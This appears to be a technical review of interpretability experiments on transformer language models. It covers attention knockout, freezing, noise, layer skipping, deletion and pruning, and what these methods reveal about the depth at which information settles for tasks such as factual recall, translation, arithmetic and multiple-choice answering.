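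Attention knockout increases the weights on the tokens that remain available, because the weights must still sum to one. Suppose a head gives 0.90 of its attention to the first token, 0.08 to the other earlier tokens and 0.02 to the last token itself. Blocking every earlier token raises the last token's weight on itself from 0.02 to 1, so the head adds 50 times as much of that token's own value. If the first token stays available, the last token's weight on itself rises only to about 0.022. Zhou and colleagues left the first token available in their experiments on negation, which avoids most of this disturbance.

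### Freezing, noise and skipping

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested four open models without retraining them. They gave Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, which have 32 layers each, three text tasks. These models did very badly at arithmetic, so for that task they used Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics. They intervened at a chosen layer $k$ in four ways:

- Freezing. The earlier tokens keep their vectors from layer $k$ in all later layers, and the last token continues to attend to them. This tests whether the earlier tokens need further processing.
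- Noise. Random vectors of the same length replace the earlier tokens' vectors at layer $k$, or the experimenter shuffles the entries of the original vectors. This tests whether the last token still needs their content.
- Swapping. The vectors for one country replace those for another, as in the experiment with Italy and France.
- Skipping. The model omits attention in every layer from $k$ upward.

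Freezing is a much weaker test than the others, because the last token can still collect anything in the earlier tokens' vectors at layer $k$. Only skipping actually removes attention from layer $k$ upward.

The capitals task had 194 countries, and each prompt included one worked example. Freezing was harmless from about layer 15, halfway through the models, while noise became harmless only from somewhere between about layers 20 and 25. This suggests that by the middle layers the earlier tokens already contained everything the last token needed from them, but that information took several more layers to reach the last token.

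In almost every case, accuracy stayed close to chance as $k$ increased up to some layer, then rose sharply. That layer ranged from 8 for freezing in Llama 2 to 25 for shuffling in Yi. The swaps gave a similar boundary, roughly two thirds of the way up the model.

The other tasks were less uniform:

| Task and model | Freezing harmless from | Noise harmless from |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals: Llama 2, Mistral, Yi | about layer 15 | about layers 20 to 25 |
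| Single-digit sums: Llemma | layer 16 | the last tenth of the layers |
| SQuAD: Llama 2 | about layer 20 | about layers 25 to 27 |
| SQuAD: Yi | layer 25 | never fully |
| SQuAD: Mistral | layer 30 | never fully |

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used 1,000 questions from SQuAD, in which the model has to find the answer to a question in an accompanying paragraph. Llama 2 did slightly better than the intact model when they blocked attention from a late enough layer onward, but Mistral didn't match its normal accuracy until they left the first 30 of its 32 layers untouched. The result seems to depend on the combination of model and task, since Llama 2 did the same task without attention near the top, and Mistral did well on capitals. A settling depth measured on one model may therefore be wrong for another of the same size.

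The last task was to summarise 100 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Freezing from about layer 20 left Llama 2's summaries as good as before or slightly better, and Mistral's close to normal but clearly worse. Noise made both models' summaries substantially worse. Yi matched its normal score under every manipulation that started near the top layers. On all three text tasks, skipping attention had about the same effect as shuffling. Skipping attention from layer 27 onward did not harm Llama 2's performance on SQuAD.

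Each token of a summary passes through the whole stack, so it can collect information from the article in the lower layers even if the experimenter has blocked attention in the upper ones. By layer $k$, the model has collected the information it needs to predict the next token, not the whole summary. An engineer who uses this result can stop storing keys and values for the upper layers, but still needs them in the lower layers for every token.

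### The puzzle of arithmetic

The arithmetic task consisted of 110 problems with two numbers, such as "1+2=", and 1,210 with three. Llemma solved about 80% of the two-number problems and 50% of the three-number problems. Skipping attention from any layer onward reduced its accuracy to chance. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest this is because every token in a sum is critical, so the model has to use attention throughout its layers.

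In their noise experiment, however, replacing the earlier tokens with random vectors in the last tenth of the layers left accuracy similar to the intact model's, so by then the last token needed nothing more from the digits. Skipping attention in those layers still reduced accuracy to chance, so that drop can't come from missing information about the digits. It may come from losing the sublayer's average output or what the last token gains by attending to itself.

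Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, provide better evidence about when arithmetic needs attention. They studied calculations that a model answers without writing out its reasoning. They suppressed input-specific computation in the initial layers, let information move between tokens only in a few middle layers, and confined the remaining computation to the last token. The restricted model kept high accuracy on a wide variety of calculation tasks. Arithmetic in the models they tested therefore seems to follow the same pattern as the capitals task, in which the model gathers the information it needs at the last token in the middle layers and computes the answer there later.

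### Translation: the task settles before the sentence

A model can finish processing different kinds of information in a prompt at different depths. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, separated the task from the text it applies to. They gave models five example translations between English and French, followed by a new sentence. The only labels were "Q:" and "A:", so the model had to recognise the task from the examples or from an instruction.

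Sia and colleagues blocked all later tokens from attending to the examples, starting at a chosen layer and continuing through every layer above it. If the model still translated, the tokens of the new sentence must already have encoded the task. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100.

The score was close to zero when the cut-off was very early. In the middle layers, moving the cut-off one layer later could raise the score by more than 20 points. In Llama-7B, which has 32 layers, the score then levelled off around layer 14 for translation into English and layer 18 for translation into French. It levelled off around layers 15 to 20 of 30 in BLOOM-3B, and around layer 25 of 32 in GPT-Neo-2.7B. Instruction tuning did not noticeably change where the plateau began in Llama-7B, and neither did the number of examples in GPT-Neo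 and BLOOM.

These depths mark when the models had recognised the task, not when they had finished using the prompt. Sia and colleagues tested this by also blocking attention to the sentence being translated, so the model could attend only to the words it had already generated. In Llama-7B and GPT-Neo, translation then never matched normal performance, however deep the layer where blocking began. This makes sense because the task stays the same throughout the translation, while each new word may depend on a different part of the source sentence.

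An extended version, *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?*, repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. Performance levelled off at similar depths, around layer 13 for translation into English and layer 16 for translation into French. Unlike the older Llama model, this one also eventually stopped needing attention to the new sentence, though often only a few layers before the end. That effect was much weaker in GPT-Neo and BLOOM.

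They also tested code generation. Given short Python programs as examples, StarCoder2, a model trained mainly on code, had recognised the task by layer 19 in its 3-billion-parameter version and by layers 20 to 23 in its 7-billion-parameter version. Llama 2, which wrote poor code, improved only gradually as the cut-off moved to later layers. A sharp levelling-off in performance may therefore be typical only of tasks that the model does well.

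Removing attention from one layer at a time gave a different result, particularly in GPT-Neo. Above about layer 15, removing attention from any single layer left its translations close to normal. But blocking attention to the examples in all the layers from there upward still made the translations worse, and the score didn't level off until the cut-off reached about layer 25. So in roughly ten layers, no single attention sublayer is essential, but the model still needs some of them to use the examples. GPT-Neo is a real case of the problem that the six-layer model illustrated.

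Sia and colleagues estimate how much computation a model could save by ignoring the examples after the task settles. If the model has $n$ layers, the task settles at layer $r$, and the prompt has $m$ examples of about the same length as the new sentence, the saving is approximately

$$\frac{n-r}{n} \times \frac{m}{m+1}.$$

For Llama-7B with $r = 14$ and five examples, the saving is 47%, which the researchers report as about 45%. It comes from ignoring part of the prompt rather than from removing attention. When the researchers trained a switch for every head in GPT-Neo and BLOOM and penalised heads that stayed on, only about 10% of the heads switched off, perhaps because heads that no longer need the examples are still needed to process the sentence.

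Translation is easy to recognise from examples, but other tasks may need more processing. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) found that Gemma-2 2B learns a task from examples in the prompt by first adding context to the representations of individual examples and then combining them. The importance of the first step varied by task and may be greater when the examples are ambiguous.

### Facts: finding where the transfer happens

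Blocking all attention above layer $k$ shows by which layer the last token has finished collecting information, but not which layers delivered it. Geva and colleagues looked for those layers by blocking attention in a sliding window of layers. They used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple", and kept about 1,200 prompts that each model answered correctly. Each window covered nine of the 48 layers in a GPT-2 model and five of the 28 in GPT-J.

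Blocking the last token's attention to the subject, "Beats Music", in a window of middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation, lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. So information about the relation seems to reach the last token before information about the subject does. The order was the same when the relation came before the subject in the sentence.

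If blocking attention in a window of layers has no effect, the information might still pass in another layer, so the result doesn't show that the representation has settled. Geva and colleagues used windows instead of single layers partly for this reason. They also acknowledge that information can leak through earlier layers, which would make a transfer look less important than it is.

Further experiments show that a lot of processing happens at the subject before the last token collects information from it. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the subject's last token and checked how many of the top 50 predicted words appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share of related words rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Zeroing ten consecutive early feed-forward sublayers at that token reduced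 the share at layer 40 of GPT-2 by about 88%, while zeroing attention there reduced it by less than 30%.

Attention then selected the relevant fact. In 68.2% of the prompts, at least one attention sublayer in GPT-2 added to the last token a vector whose top predicted word was the model's final answer. In the subject's vector, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average, so the heads in these sublayers had to pick it out from many other words rather than simply copy it. When Geva and colleagues gave these heads subject vectors from earlier layers, the share of prompts with such an update fell by up to half.

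This fits the result from the capitals task, in which freezing became harmless several layers earlier than noise did. The country's vector needs processing first, and the last token can use the result later. But models differ in which sublayers contribute most to this processing. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early attention at the subject's last token contributes more than the feed-forward sublayers in models based on Qwen. The later transfer to the last token seems more consistent across models. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) found that blocking information from the subject to the last token in late-middle layers clearly lowered the probability of the right answer in GPT-2 and in two Mamba models, which use state-space layers.

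### Classifying text

The most detailed knockout results for text classification come from Khan and colleagues. Their 28-layer encoder, Laya, scores a separate marker token for each answer option. Their earlier result showed that the markers collect the names of the options mainly in layers 14 to 17. Khan and colleagues had predicted that this would happen in the first third of the network, based on what researchers know about similar encoders.

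To check the depth, they ran each question once with the option names on the correct descriptions and once with the names moved to the wrong ones, which often changed the answer. They then copied the markers' vectors from the first run into the second and measured how much of the lost margin returned. Copying before layer 13 restored less than 5%. At layer 16, it restored 90% on the question types they had used to choose the layers and 70% on the others, and by layer 20 it restored at least 96% on both.

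Copying the name tokens' vectors gave the opposite pattern. On the first group of questions, it restored 90% at layer 15, 56% at layer 16 and nothing at layer 24. By layer 24, the information about the names had moved to the markers, so correcting the name tokens' vectors no longer helped.

The model's use of the names was spread over several layers and many heads. Blocking attention to the names in layer 16 alone lowered the share of answers that followed a misplaced name by 41.2 points, compared with 50.7 points for blocking it in layers 14 to 17. Removing the most influential of the 448 heads lowered the share by only 8.8 points. A head's attention to the names was essentially uncorrelated with the effect of removing that head (0.01), but across windows of layers the correlation was 0.73.

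One control shows how a knockout can mislead. Khan and colleagues blocked the markers from attending to the text in all 28 layers, and accuracy was still 90.3%. This can't mean that the markers contained the necessary information from the start, because a classifier needs the text. The blocked markers could still get information about the text through other tokens. Laya also has two more transformer layers after the encoder, which mix all the tokens' vectors before it scores the markers. An experimenter has to block every route to the read-out before concluding that a representation has settled.

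Probing a language model gives less definite results for sentiment. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) trained a classifier on the activations of Llama-3.2-3B and let it learn how much weight to give each layer. On sentences from film reviews, the classifier put most weight on layers 17 to 28 for correctly classified favourable sentences, and on the embedding and the last layer for unfavourable ones. The weight on the embedding may reflect individual negative words. These weights describe the added classifier, and a knockout would be needed to identify the layers Llama itself relies on.

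### Images inside a language model

Vision-language models convert an image into tokens and pass them through a language model together with the question. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied how irrelevant images interfere with the answer. They took 2,323 questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly with one relevant image but incorrectly after they added five irrelevant ones. They then blocked attention to the irrelevant images and counted how many answers became correct again.

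| Tokens blocked from attending to the irrelevant images | Layers | Answers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| All text tokens | 9–17 of 0–27 | 47% |
| All text tokens | all 28 | 57% |
| Only the token that produces the answer | 9–17 of 0–27 | 3% |

Blocking attention only for the token that produces the answer had almost no effect, because the question tokens had already taken in information from the irrelevant images and passed it on. Testing only the direct connection would not have revealed this route.

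Blocking all the text tokens in the model's top ten layers (18 to 27) recovered between 5% and 13% of the answers, depending on the benchmark. This blocked one kind of information from layer 18 upward, but most of the harmful information had already reached the text by then. The method can therefore be used to find when it is too late to keep interference out, as well as when useful information has settled.

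Wu, Kim and Akata (2026), in *From Drop-off to Recovery*, used knockouts to study image tokens in models that connect an image encoder to the language model Vicuna-7B. The researchers trained a linear probe on each layer to label every image patch as ceiling, wall, sky and so on. The probes' accuracy fell when the image entered the language model, rose sharply in that model's early layers, and levelled off in the middle or later ones.

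To test whether attention caused the improvement, Wu and colleagues chose images in which the model confused two classes, such as ceiling patches it labelled as sky. They blocked all image tokens from attending to the patches with one of these two labels in every layer of the language model, then applied the probes they had already trained. Keeping the probes fixed matters because a new probe might learn to compensate for the blocked attention.

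Hiding the patches wrongly labelled as sky corrected the other patches' labels in earlier layers than in the intact model and left fewer mistakes at the end. Hiding the patches correctly labelled as ceiling caused more mistakes to persist into the middle and later layers. A general disturbance would probably increase mistakes in both cases, so the opposite effects are good evidence that patches use the labels of other patches. However, the evidence comes from selected images with characteristic confusions, and fixed probes can give wrong labels for vectors altered by the knockout.

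Wu and colleagues could see the effect at each depth, but they blocked attention in all layers at once, so they couldn't tell which layers caused it. Blocking attention from layer $k$ upward and applying the same fixed probes to the layers above would show at which layer a patch no longer needs information from its neighbours.

The first patch in a causal model is a natural comparison because it can never attend to any other patch. Wu and colleagues trained a second model in which all image tokens could attend to one another. Probe accuracy on the first patch was 14.35 percentage points higher in that model, and the advantage shrank for later patches. With the image encoder SigLIP, the causal model's segmentation score, which measures overlap with the true regions, peaked at 35.4 out of 100 in layer 12 and then declined. The second model's score kept rising to 41.3 at layer 32. The gains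 with the other two encoders were below half a point.

### Gathering first and processing later

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz interpret their results as two phases, one in the lower layers, where a token gathers information from earlier tokens, and one in the upper layers, where the model mainly processes that information within the token. The results on the capitals task fit this account well, as do those of Mamidanna and colleagues on calculation. Csordás and colleagues skipped layers and measured the effect on later tokens, and they also found that layers in the second half of the model had much less influence.

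The factual prompts show that the two phases overlap. The feed-forward sublayers process the subject before the last token gathers anything from it, and attention can then move a nearly complete answer to the last token. The two-phase account therefore describes the last token more accurately than the whole network. Even for the last token, the boundary between the phases depends on the task, and for Mistral on SQuAD it is so close to the last layer that there is hardly a second phase.

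Attention in later layers can also affect the output when the task doesn't need it. Blocking attention to earlier tokens from a late layer onward slightly improved Llama 2's scores on SQuAD, which means that without the block, the upper layers were still using those tokens in a way that didn't help. Zhou and colleagues found a much larger improvement when they blocked late attention on negated prompts.

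Unchanged accuracy also doesn't show that the answer itself exists at layer $k$. Suppose $r_k$ stores "Italy" and "capital" separately, and a feed-forward sublayer several layers later uses the two to retrieve "Rome". Blocking attention above $k$ would not change the answer, but it also would not change the answer if an attention head had already written "Rome" into $r_k$. In both cases, $r_k$ contains everything the later layers need from other positions, but only in the second has the model found the answer by layer $k$.

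To tell them apart, an experimenter can keep attention blocked and mean-ablate the feed-forward sublayers above $k$. If the model still answers "Rome", the vector already held the answer in a form that the final classifier could use. If it doesn't, the later feed-forward sublayers were either retrieving the answer or converting it into that form. The negated prompts are probably an example, since feed-forward sublayers were still turning the composed meaning into an answer after attention had delivered it.

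## Skipping and swapping whole layers

Blocking attention in a layer leaves its feed-forward sublayer running, whereas deleting the layer removes both. Deletion therefore can't show which sublayer mattered, but it does show whether the model needs anything from that depth. The answer depends heavily on the task. Researchers have removed a third or more of a model's layers without lowering its score on multiple-choice questions, but removing just one layer has ruined a model's performance on mathematics.

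### Deleting a layer or swapping it with its neighbour

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied decoders from five families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They either deleted one layer or swapped two neighbouring layers, without retraining. The main results come from GPT-2 and Pythia models.

The two interventions test different things. Let $f_l(h)$ be everything that layer $l$ adds to a stream $h$. The stream after layers $l$ and $l+1$ is then

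$$\begin{aligned}
\text{normal:} \quad & h + f_l(h) + f_{l+1}\big(h + f_l(h)\big) \\
\text{swapped:} \quad & h + f_{l+1}(h) + f_l\big(h + f_{l+1}(h)\big) \\
\text{layer } l \text{ deleted:} \quad & h + f_{l+1}(h)
\end{aligned}$$

Swapping two neighbouring layers changes nothing if neither uses what the other adds, but deleting one of them still removes its contribution. A swap therefore tests whether the two layers depend on each other, while a deletion tests whether the model needs what a layer adds.

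The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top-1 accuracy, measured here as how often the altered model's first choice for the next token matched the intact model's. That range evidently excludes the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model. Swapping the last two layers was similarly damaging in some models, though not in GPT-2. The middle layers were robust to both interventions, and swapping them did less damage than deleting them. So the middle layers contribute something, but each depends only weakly on what the layer just before it added.

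Even 95% agreement can be too low for a task with a long answer. If each token matched independently with a probability of 0.95, a 100-token answer would be unchanged only 0.6% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, and a differently worded answer can still be right. But Lad and colleagues measured agreement on existing text, where a wrong prediction at one token doesn't affect the next. When a model generates its own answer, each wrong token becomes part of the input for later tokens.

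### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements to propose that decoders process text in four stages:

| Stage | Where | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Join tokens into words and names | Deletion is catastrophic, and attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | Build features that depend on context | Probes for word meaning improve, but the logit lens gives no confident prediction |
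| Prediction ensembling | From about the middle | Turn features into candidates for the next token | The logit lens becomes more confident, and prediction neurons appear |
| Residual sharpening | Last layers | Remove features and candidates that add noise | Suppression neurons become more common than prediction neurons |

The second stage is the most relevant to where representations form. The researchers trained probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. The probes' accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then declined. At the peak, the logit lens still spread probability over many possible next tokens, so probes could decode the word's meaning well before the final classifier could make a confident prediction from the same residual stream.

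Prediction neurons are feed-forward neurons that strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, while suppression neurons lower the scores of particular tokens. Prediction neurons become common around the middle of the network, and their share peaks at about 85% of the depth. Lad and colleagues trained probes on 32 prediction neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes that combined several neurons outperformed any individual neuron, and sometimes the model's own predictions. If many neurons across several layers contribute to the same prediction, losing one layer should do little harm, which fits the robustness of the upper-middle layers.

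The stages are a reasonable summary of averages, but the boundaries between them are gradual. The damage from deleting the first layer is causal evidence, though some of the damage may come from giving every later layer an unfamiliar input. The evidence for feature engineering is weaker, because it mostly shows what can be decoded from the activations. Lad and colleagues also acknowledge that averaging over a million tokens can hide a middle layer that is essential for a few of them.

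### Removing a block of layers and repairing the model

Removing one layer tests whether the others can do without it. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed many neighbouring layers at once from models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. To choose a block of $n$ layers, they measured the angle between the last token's vector before and after each possible block:

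$$d(h_l, h_{l+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+n}}{\lVert h_l \rVert\, \lVert h_{l+n} \rVert}\right).$$

They averaged this distance over many texts and removed the block with the smallest average, usually a deep one that excluded the last layer. They then trained small adapters on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text to repair the damage, a step they call healing.

Accuracy on MMLU stayed almost flat as the block of removed layers grew, then fell abruptly to the 25% expected from guessing. The drop came after removing about 45% to 55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. Results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, followed a similar pattern.

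Fine-tuning limits what these results can show about the original networks, because the remaining layers may learn to do what the removed ones did. Gromov and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that ignores the angles and removes the deepest layers except the last. Before fine-tuning, this made Llama-2-70B's accuracy fall rapidly towards chance. After fine-tuning, the shortened model did about as well as one shortened by the angle rule. The fine-tuned results alone therefore don't show that the original network depended much more on the block removed by the simpler rule.

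Gromov and colleagues argue that healing repairs the mismatch between the layers on either side of the removed block and doesn't teach the model new knowledge. This is plausible, since brief training on general web text is unlikely to teach a model the answers to MMLU. The healed models are therefore good evidence that the remaining layers hold most of the knowledge MMLU tests. They don't establish that the removed layers did nothing, because repairing the mismatch can include learning to convert that knowledge into a usable form.

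The angle rule's results without healing are more informative about the original network. On MMLU, they were only modestly worse than the results with healing, so the network already had much of its robustness before any fine-tuning.

After healing, next-token loss on web text rose slowly and steadily with each additional layer removed, with no jump at the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. A shortened model can therefore lose the ability to answer MMLU questions while still predicting ordinary text nearly as well as before. The loss was already rising before that point, while accuracy held, so the removed layers had been contributing something that MMLU didn't measure.

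### How one layer affects the others

Csordás and colleagues measured how removing a layer affects the rest of the network. Most of their results come from running Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on just 10 random problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems.

They began with the intact network and compared the length of each layer's output with the length of the stream it entered:

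$$\frac{\lVert a_l + m_l \rVert}{\lVert h_l \rVert}.$$

This ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. The drop was largest for attention. The ratio should decline somewhat as the residual stream's norm grows, but that growth is gradual, so it doesn't easily explain a sharp drop at one depth.

The direction of the updates changed at about the same place. For much of the first half, the layers' outputs pointed partly against the residual stream they were added to, which suggests they were erasing features. In the second half, the outputs pointed partly along the stream, which suggests they were strengthening existing features. Csordás and colleagues note that this measure can miss a new feature if the layer also erases or strengthens an old one.

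The main experiment had three steps. They ran a prompt and saved the stream at every layer. They then ran the same prompt but skipped layer $s$, so that the stream passed it unchanged ($\bar{h}_{s+1} = \bar{h}_s$, with bars marking the second run). Finally, for every later layer $l$, they calculated how much its contribution had changed:

$$D(s, l) = \frac{\lVert (h_{l+1} - h_l) - (\bar{h}_{l+1} - \bar{h}_l) \rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1} - h_l \rVert}.$$

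Suppose layer 50 normally adds a vector of length 4. If skipping layer 20 changes that vector by 3, then $D(20, 50) = 0.75$. A value near 0 means that layer 50 adds nearly the same vector with or without layer 20.

They took the maximum of $D$ over all tokens and prompts to avoid missing a layer that matters only occasionally. A low maximum therefore means that $D$ was low at every token in those 10 problems, while a high maximum may come from a single token.

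Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed what many later layers did, while skipping one in the second half had much less effect on the layers above it. But skipping a late layer still changed the model's prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an earlier one did. The late layers seem to compute things that matter for the output but that the other late layers don't use.

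In a variant of the experiment, the researchers skipped layer $s$ for every token up to a chosen position and measured $D$ only at the tokens after it, so any effect had to travel through attention. Skipping a layer in the second half then had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. This agrees with Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's result for capital cities, where freezing the earlier tokens halfway up the network did no harm.

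The paper's abstract reports that later layers have a much smaller effect on output predictions, but this holds for future tokens and not for the current one. The difference matters when deleting those layers, because each token in a 200-token answer is the current one when the model predicts what comes next.

### Whether harder problems use more layers

If a model solved a problem in steps, with each layer building on earlier results, harder problems should need more depth. Csordás and colleagues looked for this with a depth score:

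$$d = \sum_{l} l\,\frac{e_l}{\sum_m e_m},$$

where $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$ on future tokens. In a four-layer model with effects of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the score is about 1.7. With effects of 1, 1, 2 and 2, it is about 2.8. The score didn't rise with the difficulty of competition maths problems or with the number of facts that a question required the model to combine. There were 20 examples at each level.

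This score counts only work that a token passes on to later tokens, so it would miss extra work that the upper layers do on the token that produces the answer. A second test, on Llama 3.1 8B, partly covers that gap. The researchers replaced one token's vector at one layer with an average vector and measured how much the answer changed. In a simple arithmetic problem, every number mattered until about the middle of the network and hardly at all after that. Numbers needed for later steps of the calculation didn't stay important into later layers, as they would have if the model worked through the steps in order.

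They also trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 14B from that of the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers. But small transformers that they trained from scratch on maths problems used more depth for later steps, so the architecture allows this.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the work to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They defined the effective depth in three ways: the layer where the average cosine between updates and stream turns from negative to positive, the layer where the logit lens's divergence from the final output falls below half its maximum, and the layer where the lens's top five tokens first overlap with the final top five by more than 0.3.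 On GSM8K, the instruction-tuned models gave these results, as shares of the total depth:

| Model | Layers | Cosine turns positive | Divergence halves | Top-five overlap passes 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

By any one measure, the share changes little with model size. It also stayed roughly the same across HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME (a high-school maths competition), and between ordinary models and versions trained to write long chains of reasoning. Hu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models improve by writing more text rather than by doing deeper computation for each token.

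The three measures give different estimates of how much of the network is effective. The 32-billion-parameter model appears to switch to refinement after 73% of its layers by one measure and 95% by another. If the top five tokens barely match the final ones until the last few layers, it is hard to argue that the model has nearly finished by the middle. The lens may also decode the earlier layers inaccurately. Hu and colleagues call their measures somewhat unstable. For the smallest reasoning model, the divergence measure gives layers 20 and 24 on two tasks but layer 1 on GSM8K, which is plainly wrong as a depth.

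### Mathematics and factual recall

Removing layers does much more damage on some tasks than on others, although the depth measures hardly change between tasks. Gromov and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B got worse at GSM8K as soon as they removed any layers, while its MMLU score held steady until they had removed nearly half.

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, located some of the layers that mathematical reasoning depends on. They zero-ablated one layer at a time in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and tested the models on two sets of maths problems and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Removing one of the most important layers lowered maths accuracy by 60% to 80%. On TriviaQA, no layer beyond the first few was critical, and the largest drops were 10% to 30%.

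In Llama, the critical layers for maths were 15 and 18 of 32, near the middle. In Qwen, the critical layer was 23 of 28, well into the layers that count as refinement by other measures. Qwen still wrote fluent text without it, so the drop in maths performance doesn't seem to come from a general breakdown. The same layers were critical at all five difficulty levels. They were also critical in the base models, the instruction-tuned models and two kinds of reasoning model, so later training had not moved this part of the computation.

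The maths and TriviaQA tasks differ in answer length as well as in the kind of knowledge they test. A maths answer runs to many tokens, and one mistake can spoil the rest, while a TriviaQA answer is a few words long. If removing a layer made each token slightly less reliable, maths would suffer more even if the layer did nothing specific to maths. In that case, though, we would expect moderate damage from removing any of many layers, and Nepal and colleagues found severe damage from removing any of a few.

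*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) removed single layers from several models and tested them on GSM8K, on writing Python functions and on summarising news. Some layers were dispensable, including early ones in Qwen and some deep ones in Llama. Removing others caused sharp drops in both maths and code. The depths of these critical layers differed between model families and tasks, so a critical layer's position in one model does not reliably predict where one will be in another.

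### Abstract rules in the middle layers

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for the depth at which a model represents a rule independently of the words that express it. They gave Qwen3-8B sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same ABBA pattern with different words. They trained a linear probe on one vocabulary to identify the pattern from what a layer adds to the residual stream, then tested it on the other vocabulary, where a probe that had only memorised words would fail.

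Middle layers gave the best results. At about the same depth, a probe for the word itself became less accurate. This is good evidence that the middle layers make the pattern decodable in a form that doesn't depend on the vocabulary.

They then skipped layers using the same formula for $D$ as Csordás and colleagues. Skipping middle layers disturbed the later ones most, including when they skipped a layer only while the model processed the prompt. The layers with the largest effects were therefore somewhat deeper than a simple split into an important first half and a less important second half would suggest. Like the earlier study, this one used 10 GSM8K questions for its main measurements.

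Zhang and colleagues also ranked attention heads by how much information pairs of heads carried jointly that neither head carried alone. In Gemma3-12B, removing the highest-scoring heads lowered accuracy on GSM8K the most, removing random heads lowered it less, and removing the lowest-scoring heads lowered it least. The comparison with random heads makes this stronger evidence than the ranking alone. But it doesn't connect the two halves of the study, because the heads were tested on maths problems and the probes on word patterns. The researchers have not shown that the model uses the rule the probe found to solve either task.

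### Choosing an answer and producing one

Multiple-choice tests usually compare the probabilities the model gives to a few options, so the correct option only has to be more likely than the others listed. When the model writes its own answer by always taking the most likely token, the right token has to be more likely than every other token in the vocabulary. Suppose removing a layer lowers the right token's probability from 0.5 to 0.2, and a token that isn't among the options rises to 0.3. The written answer changes, but the multiple-choice answer stays correct as long as the other options are below 0.2.

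Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, tested this by asking the same questions in both formats. They zeroed half of the individual weights in Qwen3-8B instead of removing layers, so their results show what the format can hide but not at which depth. They used 200 questions in each of several languages and looked at those the intact model answered correctly in both formats.

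After pruning, the model could still pick the right answer but no longer write it for 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. In these cases, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 among about 152,000 tokens. Pruning lowered the score for the single most likely answer by 9.1 points, but it lowered the score by only 0.7 points, from 57.0% to 56.3%, when the researchers drew ten varied answers per question and counted a success if any was right.

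The gap hardly changed when Wen and colleagues used wrong answers that looked similar to the right one, so it wasn't caused by wrong options that were easy to rule out. Strict marking might explain some of it. In their example, the intact model dated the discovery of the Azores to "Around 1427" and the pruned model answered "the 15th century", which is true but counts as wrong. Adding one worked example to the prompt reduced the loss in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5, perhaps partly because it showed the model how precise to be.

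Research on layer removal still relies heavily on multiple-choice questions. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) removed layers from Llama and Qwen models step by step to study why accuracy collapses. It focused on multiple-choice reasoning and left open-ended answers to future work.

Answer format can't be the whole explanation, though. Gromov and colleagues also had the shortened Llama-2-70B write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions. Accuracy again stayed fairly flat as they removed layers, but it started at about 43%, compared with 69% without the reasoning. On HellaSwag, which is multiple choice, the score fell as soon as they removed any layers. They take this as initial evidence that deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for knowledge, whatever the answer format. HellaSwag may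 be a poor test of that claim, because its score depends on predicting ordinary text well, and that ability worsened steadily with every layer removed.

### Underused layers or unmeasured work

Csordás and colleagues favour the view that models underuse their later layers. Those layers add relatively little, barely affect future tokens and don't become more active on harder problems. For most tasks only the few most probable tokens matter, so they consider it wasteful to spend half the network on adjusting probabilities. The flat MMLU curves and the stable effective depth in Qwen models support this view.

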